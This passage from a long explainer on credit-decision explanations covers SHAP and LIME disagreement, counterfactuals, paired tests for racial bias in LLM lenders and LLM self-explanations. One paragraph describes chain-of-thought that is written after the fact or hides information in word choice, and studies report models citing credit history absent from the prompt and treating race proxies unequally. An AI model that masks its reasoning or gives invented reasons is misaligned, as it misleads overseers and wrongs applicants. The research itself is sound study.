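| Debts as a share of income | 28% | 36% | 38% | 40% | 48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

With a width of 2 percentage points, the copies at 28% and 48% have almost no weight, and the fitted slope is −0.005, so each extra point of debt appears to lower the risk by half a percentage point. With a width of 20 points, all five copies count and the slope is about +0.009. The sign changes at a width of about 5 points. Both slopes describe the model correctly at their own scale, and nothing in the formula determines which scale to use. With a very narrow width, few copies carry any weight, so the result depends heavily on chance. The slope may also be zero almost everywhere if the model uses gradient-boosted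 trees, because their output moves in steps.

### Noise, poor fit and impossible applicants

Two runs of LIME on the same applicant produce slightly different coefficients because they use different random copies. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results.

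Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the noise on 120 cases from US census data, where a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Each LIME run used 5,000 altered copies. The median rank correlation between two runs on the same case was 0.944, versus 0.997 for KernelSHAP. In the median case the top three features stayed the same, so at this sample size the noise mostly affects the lower ranks. But 5,000 calls per applicant is more than eleven times the 440 that AlMarri and colleagues used to explain an LLM scorer with SHAP. A lender that cut the number to 500 to save money would have roughly three times as much noise, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies.

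Patel also found that the linear model fit poorly, which more copies would not fix. In the median case, it accounted for only about 55% of the weighted variation in the forest's predictions around the person, and in a fifth of explanations it accounted for less than half. Ribeiro and colleagues had noted that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the case, that no faithful linear explanation exists, and they suggested reporting the quality of the fit to the user. The fit improved to 62% when Patel restored the software's default setting, which sorts each numerical feature into four bins, but the coefficients then refer to membership of a bin instead of being slopes.

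Like some versions of SHAP, LIME creates many applicants who could not exist. It changes features independently, so it may produce a 22-year-old with 25 years of credit history or, if the data have a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation, someone with two occupations or none. People who control a model can also manipulate its attributions to hide what drives its decisions.

### SHAP and LIME on the same loan model

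In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) compared the two methods on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, 21.8% of which ended in default. They trained four sets of gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, then a second, smaller network to combine the five outputs. This stacked ensemble reached a ROC-AUC of 0.954 on 6,517 applications held back for testing, against 0.940 for a random forest. At the cut-offs they chose, it caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than the random forest did.

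Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP to 100 of the test applicants and LIME to 50 to explain the whole ensemble, then ranked the 17 features by average importance under each method. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. Kendall's tau between the rankings of the eight shared features was 0.43, meaning the methods put 20 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would produce a tau at least this far from zero about 18% of the time (p = 0.18). With only eight features, however, the test could easily miss a real but moderate agreement.

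The tau also leaves out the most striking disagreement. LIME ranked home ownership first, but SHAP ranked it eleventh, so it was not among the eight shared features. Some of the difference may come from the samples, since the LIME and SHAP averages cover different numbers of applicants. Even so, the choice of explanation method seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. Pratama and Tseng's SHAP rankings for the five component models had an average tau of 0.78 between them.

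The paper's finding about income is weaker than it looks. Income had the same sign for only 53 of the 100 applicants, which the paper describes as close to a coin flip. But this compares different applicants, not repeated runs on the same one. SHAP measures each applicant against a baseline, so even a simple scorecard in which higher income always lowers risk would give people with below-average incomes a positive attribution and people with above-average incomes a negative one. One would expect such a model to produce a split near 50–50. To show that the sign is unreliable, one would have to rerun SHAP on the same applicants, or find people with low incomes whose income supposedly lowered their risk and check those cases.

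Two other measurements are more worrying. Changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted risk by an average of 7.8 percentage points, which makes the model hard to approximate with a straight line. Attributions also varied widely within groups of similar applicants, although the measure of variation divides by the average attribution and so exaggerates the spread when that average is near zero.

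For a refused applicant, the most important result is that a past default ranked 16th of 17 features in the ensemble, although it was one of the strongest signs of risk in a logistic regression on the same data. Pratama and Tseng attribute this to the loan grade in the data, which runs from A to G and already reflects the applicant's credit history. They suggest that the ensemble relies on the grade, which ranked second, and gains little more from the default record. Retraining the ensemble without the grade would be a good test of this explanation.

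If they are right, a list of reasons based on these attributions would name the loan grade and omit the default. The list would be faithful to the ensemble, but the grade is itself a judgment of the applicant, who needs to know what led to it. If the default on file belonged to someone else with a similar name, an applicant whose letter mentioned only the grade would have no reason to check.

Pratama and Tseng averaged the SHAP and LIME scores and passed the largest averages to a language model, which wrote a rationale. They concede that averaging two rankings that disagree does not produce a consensus. The result depends partly on how one rescales the two sets of scores.

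### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee had seen a loan refusal where, according to one explanation, a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal and, according to another, it weighed against refusal.

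Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several datasets. The methods disagreed more on a dataset with 20 features on 1,000 German loan applicants than on a criminal-justice dataset with seven features, and at least as much for a neural network as for a logistic regression. When practitioners were shown pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or offered no way of deciding.

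*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested whether some tools explain credit refusals better than others. Researchers from Stanford and the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab built several models using real credit bureau data and selected 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10%. Five companies and four open-source tools each identified four features behind every refusal.

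The researchers had no record of the true reasons, so they used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse these neighbours too. In the second, they improved the four features where possible and counted how many applicants the model would approve. The table shows the averages for SHAP tools that picked the features with the largest positive values, for LIME tools, and for features chosen at random. The complex models, boosted trees and a neural network, used hundreds of features.

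| | SHAP | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: neighbours approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: approved after improvement (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: neighbours approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: approved after improvement | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was barely better than chance. Part of its gap with SHAP probably comes from how the tools ranked features. Two of the three LIME tools ranked them by absolute size, so features that had lowered the applicant's risk could appear among the reasons for refusal. Two SHAP tools also ranked by absolute size and appear to have done worse as a result, since the averages imply that the model approved about 19% of their neighbours, compared with 4% for the SHAP tools in the table.

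Tools of the same type also disagreed with each other. On the complex models, two SHAP tools that ranked by positive values shared an average of 1.79 of their four features, and two LIME tools shared only 0.31. When Blattner and colleagues grouped the features into 14 broader categories, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, the averages rose to 2.25 and 1.51. Much of the disagreement was therefore between closely related features, although broader categories also make chance agreement more likely.

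More recent work on credit has not settled the matter. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models of credit card default in Taiwan. The rankings of the strongest and weakest features were stable, but those in the middle often changed. The first reason in a refusal letter is therefore probably more stable than later ones. In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Ye and Chen (2025) applied SHAP and LIME to loans from the online lender Prosper and concluded, more optimistically, that complex models can be as explainable as simple ones. But they did not compare the stability or fidelity of the explanations, which are the properties in doubt.

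*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This might make the model easier to explain, but two methods can also agree on a wrong explanation.

### Whether the methods answer different questions

One reply to this disagreement is that SHAP and LIME measure different things, so there is no reason to expect the same result. The debts example supports this. With a baseline borrower at 28%, the SHAP attribution for debts is +0.10, while LIME with a narrow width gives a negative slope, and both results are true of the model.

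*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) extends this argument to the tests of explanations. A list of reasons for a refusal may mean that the listed features are enough to produce it, or that it would not have happened without them. Suppose that a past default and high debts would each lead to refusal by themselves. Naming only the default is correct in the first sense but wrong in the second, because the model would still refuse the applicant for the high debts. The FinRegLab results for logistic regression show a similar conflict, with SHAP doing better on the neighbour test and LIME on the improvement test. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single test is right for every purpose, and that people have to justify their choice of test by how they will use the explanation.

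The reply accounts for some of the disagreement between SHAP and LIME. It does not explain why different LIME tools give explanations with almost no features in common, unless their developers chose very different settings, and it does not justify using a linear model that fits the predictions badly. It is also little help to an applicant, who receives a list of reasons without being told which question it answers. Even a clear answer may be of limited use. Suppose LIME shows risk rising with income, which makes no economic sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proves that such a coefficient shows the model is inaccurate somewhere, but is not enough to contest the individual decision.

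### What a lender has to fix in advance

Two analysts at the same bank will reliably give the same reasons only if the bank has already made a number of choices for them:

1. The version of the model and the form of its inputs, including the prompt template if the model is an LLM. Patel found that sorting ages into bins changed the predicted class in at most 5.8% of cases, but moved KernelSHAP's attribution for age by 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning it did.
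2. What a reason is supposed to mean, for example a share of the gap from an approved borrower or the effect of a small change.
3. The comparison group for SHAP, or the width and binning for LIME.
4. Which features to merge, and what to call each group in the letter.
5. How many reasons to give, how to break ties, and a rule that only features that raised the risk can count.
6. The number of samples and the random seed.

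Merging features can make the last choice unnecessary. Sudjianto and Burakov use only six groups, so they can compute the Shapley values exactly and get the same answer every time. They caution that attributions can add up perfectly even when the comparison group is a poor choice. Shanklin and colleagues examined the grouped attributions that Nair and colleagues proposed at Wells Fargo. They found that the purpose of a refusal letter justifies some of the choices behind these attributions but does not settle others.

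Even with all of this settled, two analysts explaining Pratama and Tseng's ensemble could both report the loan grade and omit the past default. To prevent that, the lender would have to include how the grade is calculated in the model it explains. Removing the default would then also change the grade, so the explanation would include the default's effect on the decision.

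## Changing the application to see what changes the decision

SHAP and LIME summarize a model's outputs on many altered copies of an application as one number per feature. A lender can also give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the application that would have changed the decision. For instance, the lender can tell an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their debts had been lower. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it once on the altered application. A standard test for discrimination uses a similar procedure but alters only race or a name.

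### The nearest application that would pass

The usual definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Most refused applicants would pass with ten times their income, so a useful counterfactual has to stay as close as possible to the real application. The search for it is an optimisation:

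$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the real application, $x'$ the altered one and $y'$ the desired output, which for a lender is a risk just below the cut-off. The first term penalises missing that target and the second penalises moving away from the real application. A program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to $y'$. It starts from several random points because a search can get stuck in a local minimum. The solutions it finds can serve as alternative explanations.

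For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a borrower and the median borrower on feature $k$. Dividing by it puts dollars and percentages on a common scale. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

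The invented applicant from the first section had a predicted risk of 20% against a cut-off of 15%. Suppose the model would approve them if their debts fell from 38% to 30% of income, or if they asked for 9,000 dollars instead of 15,000. With deviations of 8 percentage points and 5,000 dollars, the two changes have distances of 1.0 and 1.2, so the explanation is the fall in debts. If the lender instead measures the deviations on borrowers whose loan sizes vary more, with a deviation of 8,000 dollars, the smaller loan has a distance of 0.75 and becomes the explanation. The reason given can therefore depend on a technical setting, as it can with SHAP's comparison group. The formula also fails for a feature such as missed payments if more than half of borrowers have none, because the deviation is then zero and the lender has to choose a weight by hand.

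Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. With an unscaled distance, the search produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to about 4. With the scaled distance, it did not change the grade average and changed the exam score by plausible amounts.

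### One applicant, two cut-offs

The applicant with high debts and a past default shows how a counterfactual differs from an attribution. The Shapley calculation divided this applicant's risk of 0.60 into a baseline of 0.10, 0.20 for the debts and 0.30 for the default.

| Change to the application | New risk | Cut-off 0.35 | Cut-off 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts back to baseline | 0.30 | Approve | Refuse |
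| No past default | 0.20 | Approve | Approve |
| Both | 0.10 | Approve | Approve |

At a cut-off of 0.35, the refusal came from the combination of the debts and the default, and changing either one would have reversed it. "You would have got the loan with lower debts" and "You would have got the loan without the default" are therefore both true, and a lender that gives only one of them leaves out an equally good reason.

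At a cut-off of 0.25, the model refuses this applicant with the default and approves them without it, whatever their debts. The Shapley values don't depend on the cut-off, so they still attribute two-fifths of the gap to debts. An applicant who read this could pay off all their debts and be refused again.

Applicants cannot undo their own default and can only wait for it to drop off their credit file. The counterfactual is still useful if the default belongs to somebody else, because it identifies the record to dispute.

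### Recourse, and how long it lasts

Recourse is the ability to get a different decision by changing something within one's power. A lender can look for it by restricting the search to changes the applicant could make, for example by fixing age and past defaults and allowing debts only to fall. With a cut-off of 0.25, the restricted search finds no way to change the decision for this applicant, since the lowest risk they can reach is 0.30. An accurate lender would tell them that nothing they can do now would help, though it may be tempted to mention debts in order to sound helpful.

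In practice, changing one feature also tends to change others. Someone who moves to a better-paid job loses their years with the old employer, so their next application won't match a counterfactual that changed only their income. Wachter and colleagues treat features as independent, which they think is reasonable for finding errors in a file. They mention calculating changes to income and career together, but think requiring a full causal model from every lender would be too difficult.

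A counterfactual explanation can go out of date. Wachter and colleagues say it aims to show what could change the outcome under the "current decision-making model". Suppose a lender with a cut-off of 0.35 tells an applicant that lower debts would be enough for approval, and the applicant spends a year paying them down. If the lender has meanwhile lowered the cut-off to 0.25, or retrained the model so that the same record now scores 0.37, it will refuse the applicant again. The explanation was faithful to the model that made the first decision, but the applicant needed a prediction of how the lender would decide a year later.

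The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile, because the search stops as soon as the application crosses the cut-off. A lender could recommend more than the minimum improvement, or promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

### Editing a prompt

To test an LLM scorer, the lender changes a value in the prompt, such as "38%" to "30%", and reads the new probability. Wachter and colleagues searched by following the model's gradients, but a firm that rents its model can't compute these without the weights, so it has to try values one by one. If risk fell steadily with debts, repeatedly halving the range would find the highest whole percentage that passes in about six calls. An LLM's output may not follow this pattern, so a careful lender would test all 38 whole percentages below the applicant's. That still takes far fewer calls than SHAP, although the number multiplies quickly when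 several features can change together.

Edits with no financial meaning can also change the answer. *Robustness is Important* (2025) reports that renaming variables, reordering columns or changing the data format changed the size of LLMs' prediction errors by up to 82% in some settings, though on general data rather than credit files. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) wrote the same loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several formats, including "age is 32, sex is female" and "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The format changed both the accuracy of ten open-weight LLMs and the gap between men and women. Most of these models did worse than a simple logistic regression.

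Those models are old by now, but newer ones still have the problem. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) had models check statements against a table. When the researchers replaced the names of the permitted answers with synonyms, 43.7% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were invalid. These were invalid answers rather than reversed verdicts, so a lender's program could ask again. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Rewording the instructions for scoring job applications changed the average score from five recent models by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale, though individual decisions can reverse while the average stays stable.

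Suppose that moving the income line to the top of the prompt lowers the invented applicant's risk from 0.20 to 0.14. The explanation "We would have approved you if our form had listed your income first" would then be a true counterfactual and faithful to the model, but useless to anybody. It is arguably also the nearest counterfactual, since no fact about the applicant has changed.

Before it writes any refusal letters, a lender can check whether a decision depends on the wording of the prompt. It could run the applicant's values through twenty templates that mean the same thing, count how often the decision flips, and then repeat the test with the debts reduced. If nearly every template leads the model to refuse the original application and approve the altered one, the debts are a sound reason for the refusal. If the decision on the original already flips with the wording, no fact in the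 application fully accounts for the refusal, and a person should probably make the decision.

### Changing only race, or a sign of it

In the law school example, the search raised Black students' exam scores and also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The search returns one small set of changes that would lead to approval and omits the others, just as an explanation that names debts can leave out the default. Wachter and colleagues expect large statistical comparisons to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

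In a paired test, the tester makes two copies of each application that differ only in a protected trait, such as race, or in a proxy for it, such as a name, and compares the model's decisions over many pairs. Economists have long tested employers this way, with identical CVs under different names.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, brought the method to mortgage lending with an experiment they ran in April 2024. They took 1,000 real US applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). Each prompt listed the terms of the loan, the applicant's income and debts, the state, the credit score and the race. It asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Bowen and colleagues then fitted

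$$y_{i,m}=\beta_{CS}\,\text{CreditScore}_{i,m}+\beta_B\,\text{Black}_{i,m}+\phi_i+u_{i,m}$$

where $y_{i,m}$ is the model's answer for version $m$ of loan $i$, $u_{i,m}$ is an error term, and $\phi_i$ is a separate constant for each loan. Because of that constant, $\beta_B$ compares versions of the same loan with each other and never one borrower with another.

GPT-4 Turbo approved the Black versions of the applications 8.5 percentage points less often and gave them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same effect on approval, and lowering it by about 30 points would have had the same effect on the rate. The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 percentage points in approval and 0.47 percentage points in the rate. On an average loan, that rate gap adds about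 $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

All eight LLMs in the study recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approvals varied more between models, partly because Meta's two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly all of the prompts that described the applicant as white, but 74% of those that described the applicant as Black.

Few lenders would put race in a prompt, so Bowen and colleagues also tried indirect signals. The gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approval and 0.10 points in the interest rate when they used names that survey respondents associated with Black or white people. The interest rate gap was 0.06 points, with no clear gap in approvals, when they used the cities in each state with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents.

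Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the original prompt, which included race, eliminated the approval gap and reduced the rate gap to 0.14 points. Telling the model to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

### Tests of newer models

These gaps were measured in models from early 2024. The slides that Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented in January 2026 still take their main results from GPT-4 Turbo. Several groups have since run related tests on newer models, but none has repeated the original prompt, which states race explicitly and asks the model to choose an interest rate.

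Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, consumer credit files and emergency patients, changing only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In lending, the models scored Black names 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. When the models ranked candidates in groups of four, being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by about as much as any demographic difference did. The study used only 12 credit files, so it covers far less variety than the study by Bowen and colleagues, which used 1,000 loans.

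Hiring decisions have changed in a similar way. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which covers 14 models, OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no significant gap. Together, these results suggest that a name now has little average effect on the decisions of leading models, but they are weaker evidence about other signals of race.

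Two mortgage studies show why it matters how an application signals race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Gemma approved 27.27% of the versions with white-sounding names and 27.13% of those with Black-sounding names. The study also found no gap in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Llama model on 8,373 real applications without names. It changed only the description of the neighbourhood, which gave its share of minority residents and its income relative to the surrounding area, and it matched the neighbourhoods closely on income. On average, Llama's refusal rate was about 12 percentage points higher for the versions with minority neighbourhoods. In New York, it refused 54.7% of applications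 when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 34.0% of the same applications when it was white.

The prompts differed in other ways too, so the signal may not explain the whole contrast. But the contrast fits a study cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Researchers in that study sent models 14.8 million prompts and found that both the size and the direction of measured bias depended on the cue used to indicate a group. A lender that tests names and finds no gap has therefore learned little about whether postcodes would produce one.

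Agarwal and colleagues also asked each model for the reasons behind its refusals and compared pairs in which it had refused both versions. Llama-Open-Finance, a version of Llama tuned for finance, cited credit history for 52.6% of the applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and for 45.9% of the same applications with a white neighbourhood. The prompt contained no credit history. Mistral 7B refused both versions at almost the same rate, so comparing only its decisions would have shown little difference. But for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the white versions.

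Instructions to be fair were much less reliable in this study than in the 2024 experiment. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised the gap for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 4.1 to 4.6. Giving Llama the role of a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1. Agarwal and colleagues used small models from 2024 and a chat format that most of them were not trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. They also gave the models no credit scores, which may have made the neighbourhood count for more. Still, a lender cannot assume that an instruction that worked on GPT-4 Turbo will work on its own model.

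### What a paired test proves, and what it misses

If two copies of an application differ in only one field and the model's answers differ consistently, that field affected the output. The test also measures the direction and size of the effect for real applicants, which SHAP does not do reliably. SHAP also cannot give an attribution for race when race reaches the model only through a name or an address, but a tester can swap either one in any prompt.

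Similar average approval rates can hide individual cases in which the name decided the outcome. Tripathy and Buckmann found near-identical rates for the two groups of names, but in 22 pairs Gemma approved one version of the application and refused the other. Of these, 12 favoured the white-sounding name and 10 the Black-sounding one. Swapping one white-sounding name for another would show whether Gemma was responding to race or to a change in wording, as it usually does. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that Gemma's internal activity still differed between the two groups of names, so equal decisions do not mean that the model has no information about race.

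The larger gap in the method is that it misses discrimination through proxies that the tester leaves unchanged. If a model never receives race, changing race cannot change its output, so it passes the test automatically. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a Southern European lender to train credit models that received no sensitive attributes. The logistic regression still gave a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group favourable decisions at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants, and for a more accurate neural network the ratio was 0.58. A paired test on ethnicity would have found no effect in either model. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered ROC-AUC by only 0.011.

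However, a difference in outcomes does not by itself show that the model treats anyone unfairly. In a separate test on 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores, Bowen and colleagues left race out of the prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended rates 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers. After they adjusted for credit score, debts and loan size relative to property value, the gap was about 0.06 points and no longer significant. With race in the prompt, the adjusted gap was 0.43 points, although Black and white borrowers were about equally likely to fall behind on their payments. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, likewise finds that race-blind underwriting software approves minority applicants less often, and that measurable risk factors explain most of the difference in lenders' refusals.

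Whether a lender may rely on such factors depends on discrimination law, and paired tests cannot settle it. A validator therefore needs paired tests to check whether the model reacts to race or a particular proxy, and a comparison of approval and default rates across groups to see the combined effect of the remaining features.

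## Asking a language model to explain its own prediction

A lender can also ask an LLM directly why it refused an applicant. The reply, called a self-explanation, takes one extra call, works with a rented model and can be understood without statistical training. But the model is still only predicting text, so its reply may just resemble what people usually write about refusals.

### Three kinds of self-explanation

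The most familiar kind of explanation is a reason given after the answer, too late to have influenced it. Suppose the model returns a 20% risk of default for the invented applicant, the lender asks why, and the model replies that debts at 38% of income are too high. This reason is faithful if the debts did raise the estimated risk, which the lender can check by lowering the debts in the prompt and running the model again. In the previous section's neighbourhood experiment, Llama-Open-Finance gave unfaithful reasons of this kind when it cited credit history for applications that contained none.

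A general statement, such as "higher debts lower the chance of repayment", describes how a feature matters across all applicants. This example is faithful if the model's estimates of repayment tend to fall as debts rise. A model could produce such a statement from what it learned about lending in training, even if it had never scored a loan.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It becomes part of the model's input, so a paragraph weighing an applicant's debts against their income can help produce the credit decision. The reasoning is faithful only if it affects the decision in the way it appears to and includes everything else that influenced the decision.

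Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways chain of thought can fail. The model may have already reached its answer and written reasoning to fit. It may need the extra text to compute its answer, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. No single test catches all three failures. Researchers test for after-the-fact reasoning by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They also damage the reasoning to see whether the answers get worse, and paraphrase it to see whether the exact wording carried hidden information.

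### Stated directions against SHAP values

Two studies from Khalifa University and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority compare LLMs' general statements with SHAP values. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (October 2025), AlMarri, Marti and colleagues used about 396,000 loans that the US online lender LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2016. Borrowers repaid about 80% of the loans in full. The researchers removed five columns, including the address and the issue date, which left 21 features.

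LightGBM was trained on 80% of the loans. Three open-weight LLMs were given no past loans, only a prompt that listed one applicant's 21 values and asked for the probability of full repayment with a brief explanation. On the remaining loans, ROC-AUC was 0.73 for LightGBM, 0.67 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone.

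In a separate prompt, AlMarri and colleagues asked each LLM whether one named feature would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. They compared the replies with SHAP values for two features. The replies matched the SHAP values for LendingClub's sub-grade, a finer version of the loan grade. For the debt-to-income ratio, all three LLMs replied that it would hurt the application. This matched the SHAP values for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma, the most accurate of the three, a high ratio appeared to raise the estimated chance of repayment. A lender that relied on Gemma's reply could therefore tell some applicants that they were refused because of their debts, even though those debts had raised their estimated chance of repayment.

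In December, AlMarri and colleagues extended the comparison to four models, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and three tasks. One task used the LendingClub test loans. Another was to predict which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt, using 20 financial ratios, and the last was to predict which of 23,001 people in Hong Kong's securities industry would not have their licence renewed within a month. The test worked as follows:

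1. The LLM scored 250 cases from each task, and SHAP assigned an attribution to every feature in every case.
2. For each numerical feature, the researchers computed the correlation between its values and its attributions. They labelled the feature positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1 and neutral otherwise.
3. In a separate call, they gave the LLM only the feature's name and the task, and asked whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. Half of these prompts also asked for a short rationale.
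4. They counted how often the reply matched the label.

Random guessing among three answers would match 33% of the time.

| | ROC-AUC on loans | Match, no rationale | Match, with rationale | Kendall's tau with LightGBM on loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.67 | 50% | 57% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 46% | 47% | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 29% | 37% | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.59 | 25% | 29% | 0.19 |

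The match rates are averages over the three tasks. Asking for a rationale raised every model's average, though it lowered the match rate in four of the twelve combinations of model and task. The last column compares how the LLM and LightGBM ranked all 21 loan features by SHAP importance. The rankings barely agreed, with an average tau of 0.15 on loans, 0.04 on bankruptcies and −0.19 on licences.

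### How much of the mismatch is unfaithfulness

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that LLMs without training examples cannot identify a feature's effect on their own classifications, but their data support a weaker claim. Each model answered for 47 features. With rationales, Gemma matched 27, well above the roughly 16 expected from guessing, while Qwen matched only 14. The counts for single tasks are too small to mean much. For example, Llama and Mistral each matched seven of the 12 numerical loan features, and random guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

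The question, which asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", was also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy data the positive class is going bankrupt, so a feature that lowers the risk of bankruptcy should get the answer "negative". But the answer "positive" for profits could mean that profits are good for the company or that knowing them helps with the classification, and both are true. On loans the positive class is full repayment, so a feature that is good for the borrower also raises the predicted probability, and "positive" is correct in both senses. Agreement was also highest on loans, where the four models together matched 52% of features with rationales, compared with 40% on licences and 36% on bankruptcies. The tasks differ in other ways too, but rewording the question to "Does a higher value raise or lower your estimate of the risk of bankruptcy?" would be an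 easy way to test whether the ambiguity lowered agreement.

AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the replies follow the wording of feature names, such as "cash" or "profit", and suggest replacing the names with neutral codes. This would remove the bias, but an LLM given no training examples that sees only "f7: 0.38" has nothing to base a prediction on.

The SHAP values are rough estimates. Averaging over 250 applicants removes much of the random error, but the cut-offs of ±0.1 are narrow for a sample of that size, so a feature with no real correlation would fall outside them and get the wrong label about one time in nine. The overlap between grade, sub-grade and interest rate may also affect the signs. The lender could avoid SHAP by scoring each of 250 applications at two levels of debt, with everything else unchanged. That takes 500 calls instead of 110,000 and tests the general statement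 directly.

Low agreement with LightGBM is not evidence that an LLM's explanations are unfaithful. In the October study, AlMarri and colleagues found that a higher interest rate raised LightGBM's estimate of repayment and lowered those of all three LLMs. If an LLM's explanation is that high rates reduce the chance of repayment, and its estimates fall as rates rise, the explanation is faithful even though LightGBM's estimates move the other way. Gemma's results also separate faithfulness from agreement with LightGBM, since its stated directions were the best of the four but its ranking of loan features had no correlation with LightGBM's.

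These models were also small and date from 2024. The studies give good reason to distrust a small LLM's account of its own scoring, but they don't show how well larger and newer models explain theirs.

### Whether an explanation helps to predict the model

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without using SHAP. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their data included US census records, used to predict who earned more than $50,000, and the results of a bank's marketing campaign.

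A model first classified one person and explained its answer. Five other LLMs, the predictors, then guessed how it would classify a second real person who differed in at most two features. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the share of correct guesses, the score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{with}-A_{without}}{1-A_{without}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the fraction of the predictors' error that an explanation removes. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so every model's explanations carried some information about its behaviour.

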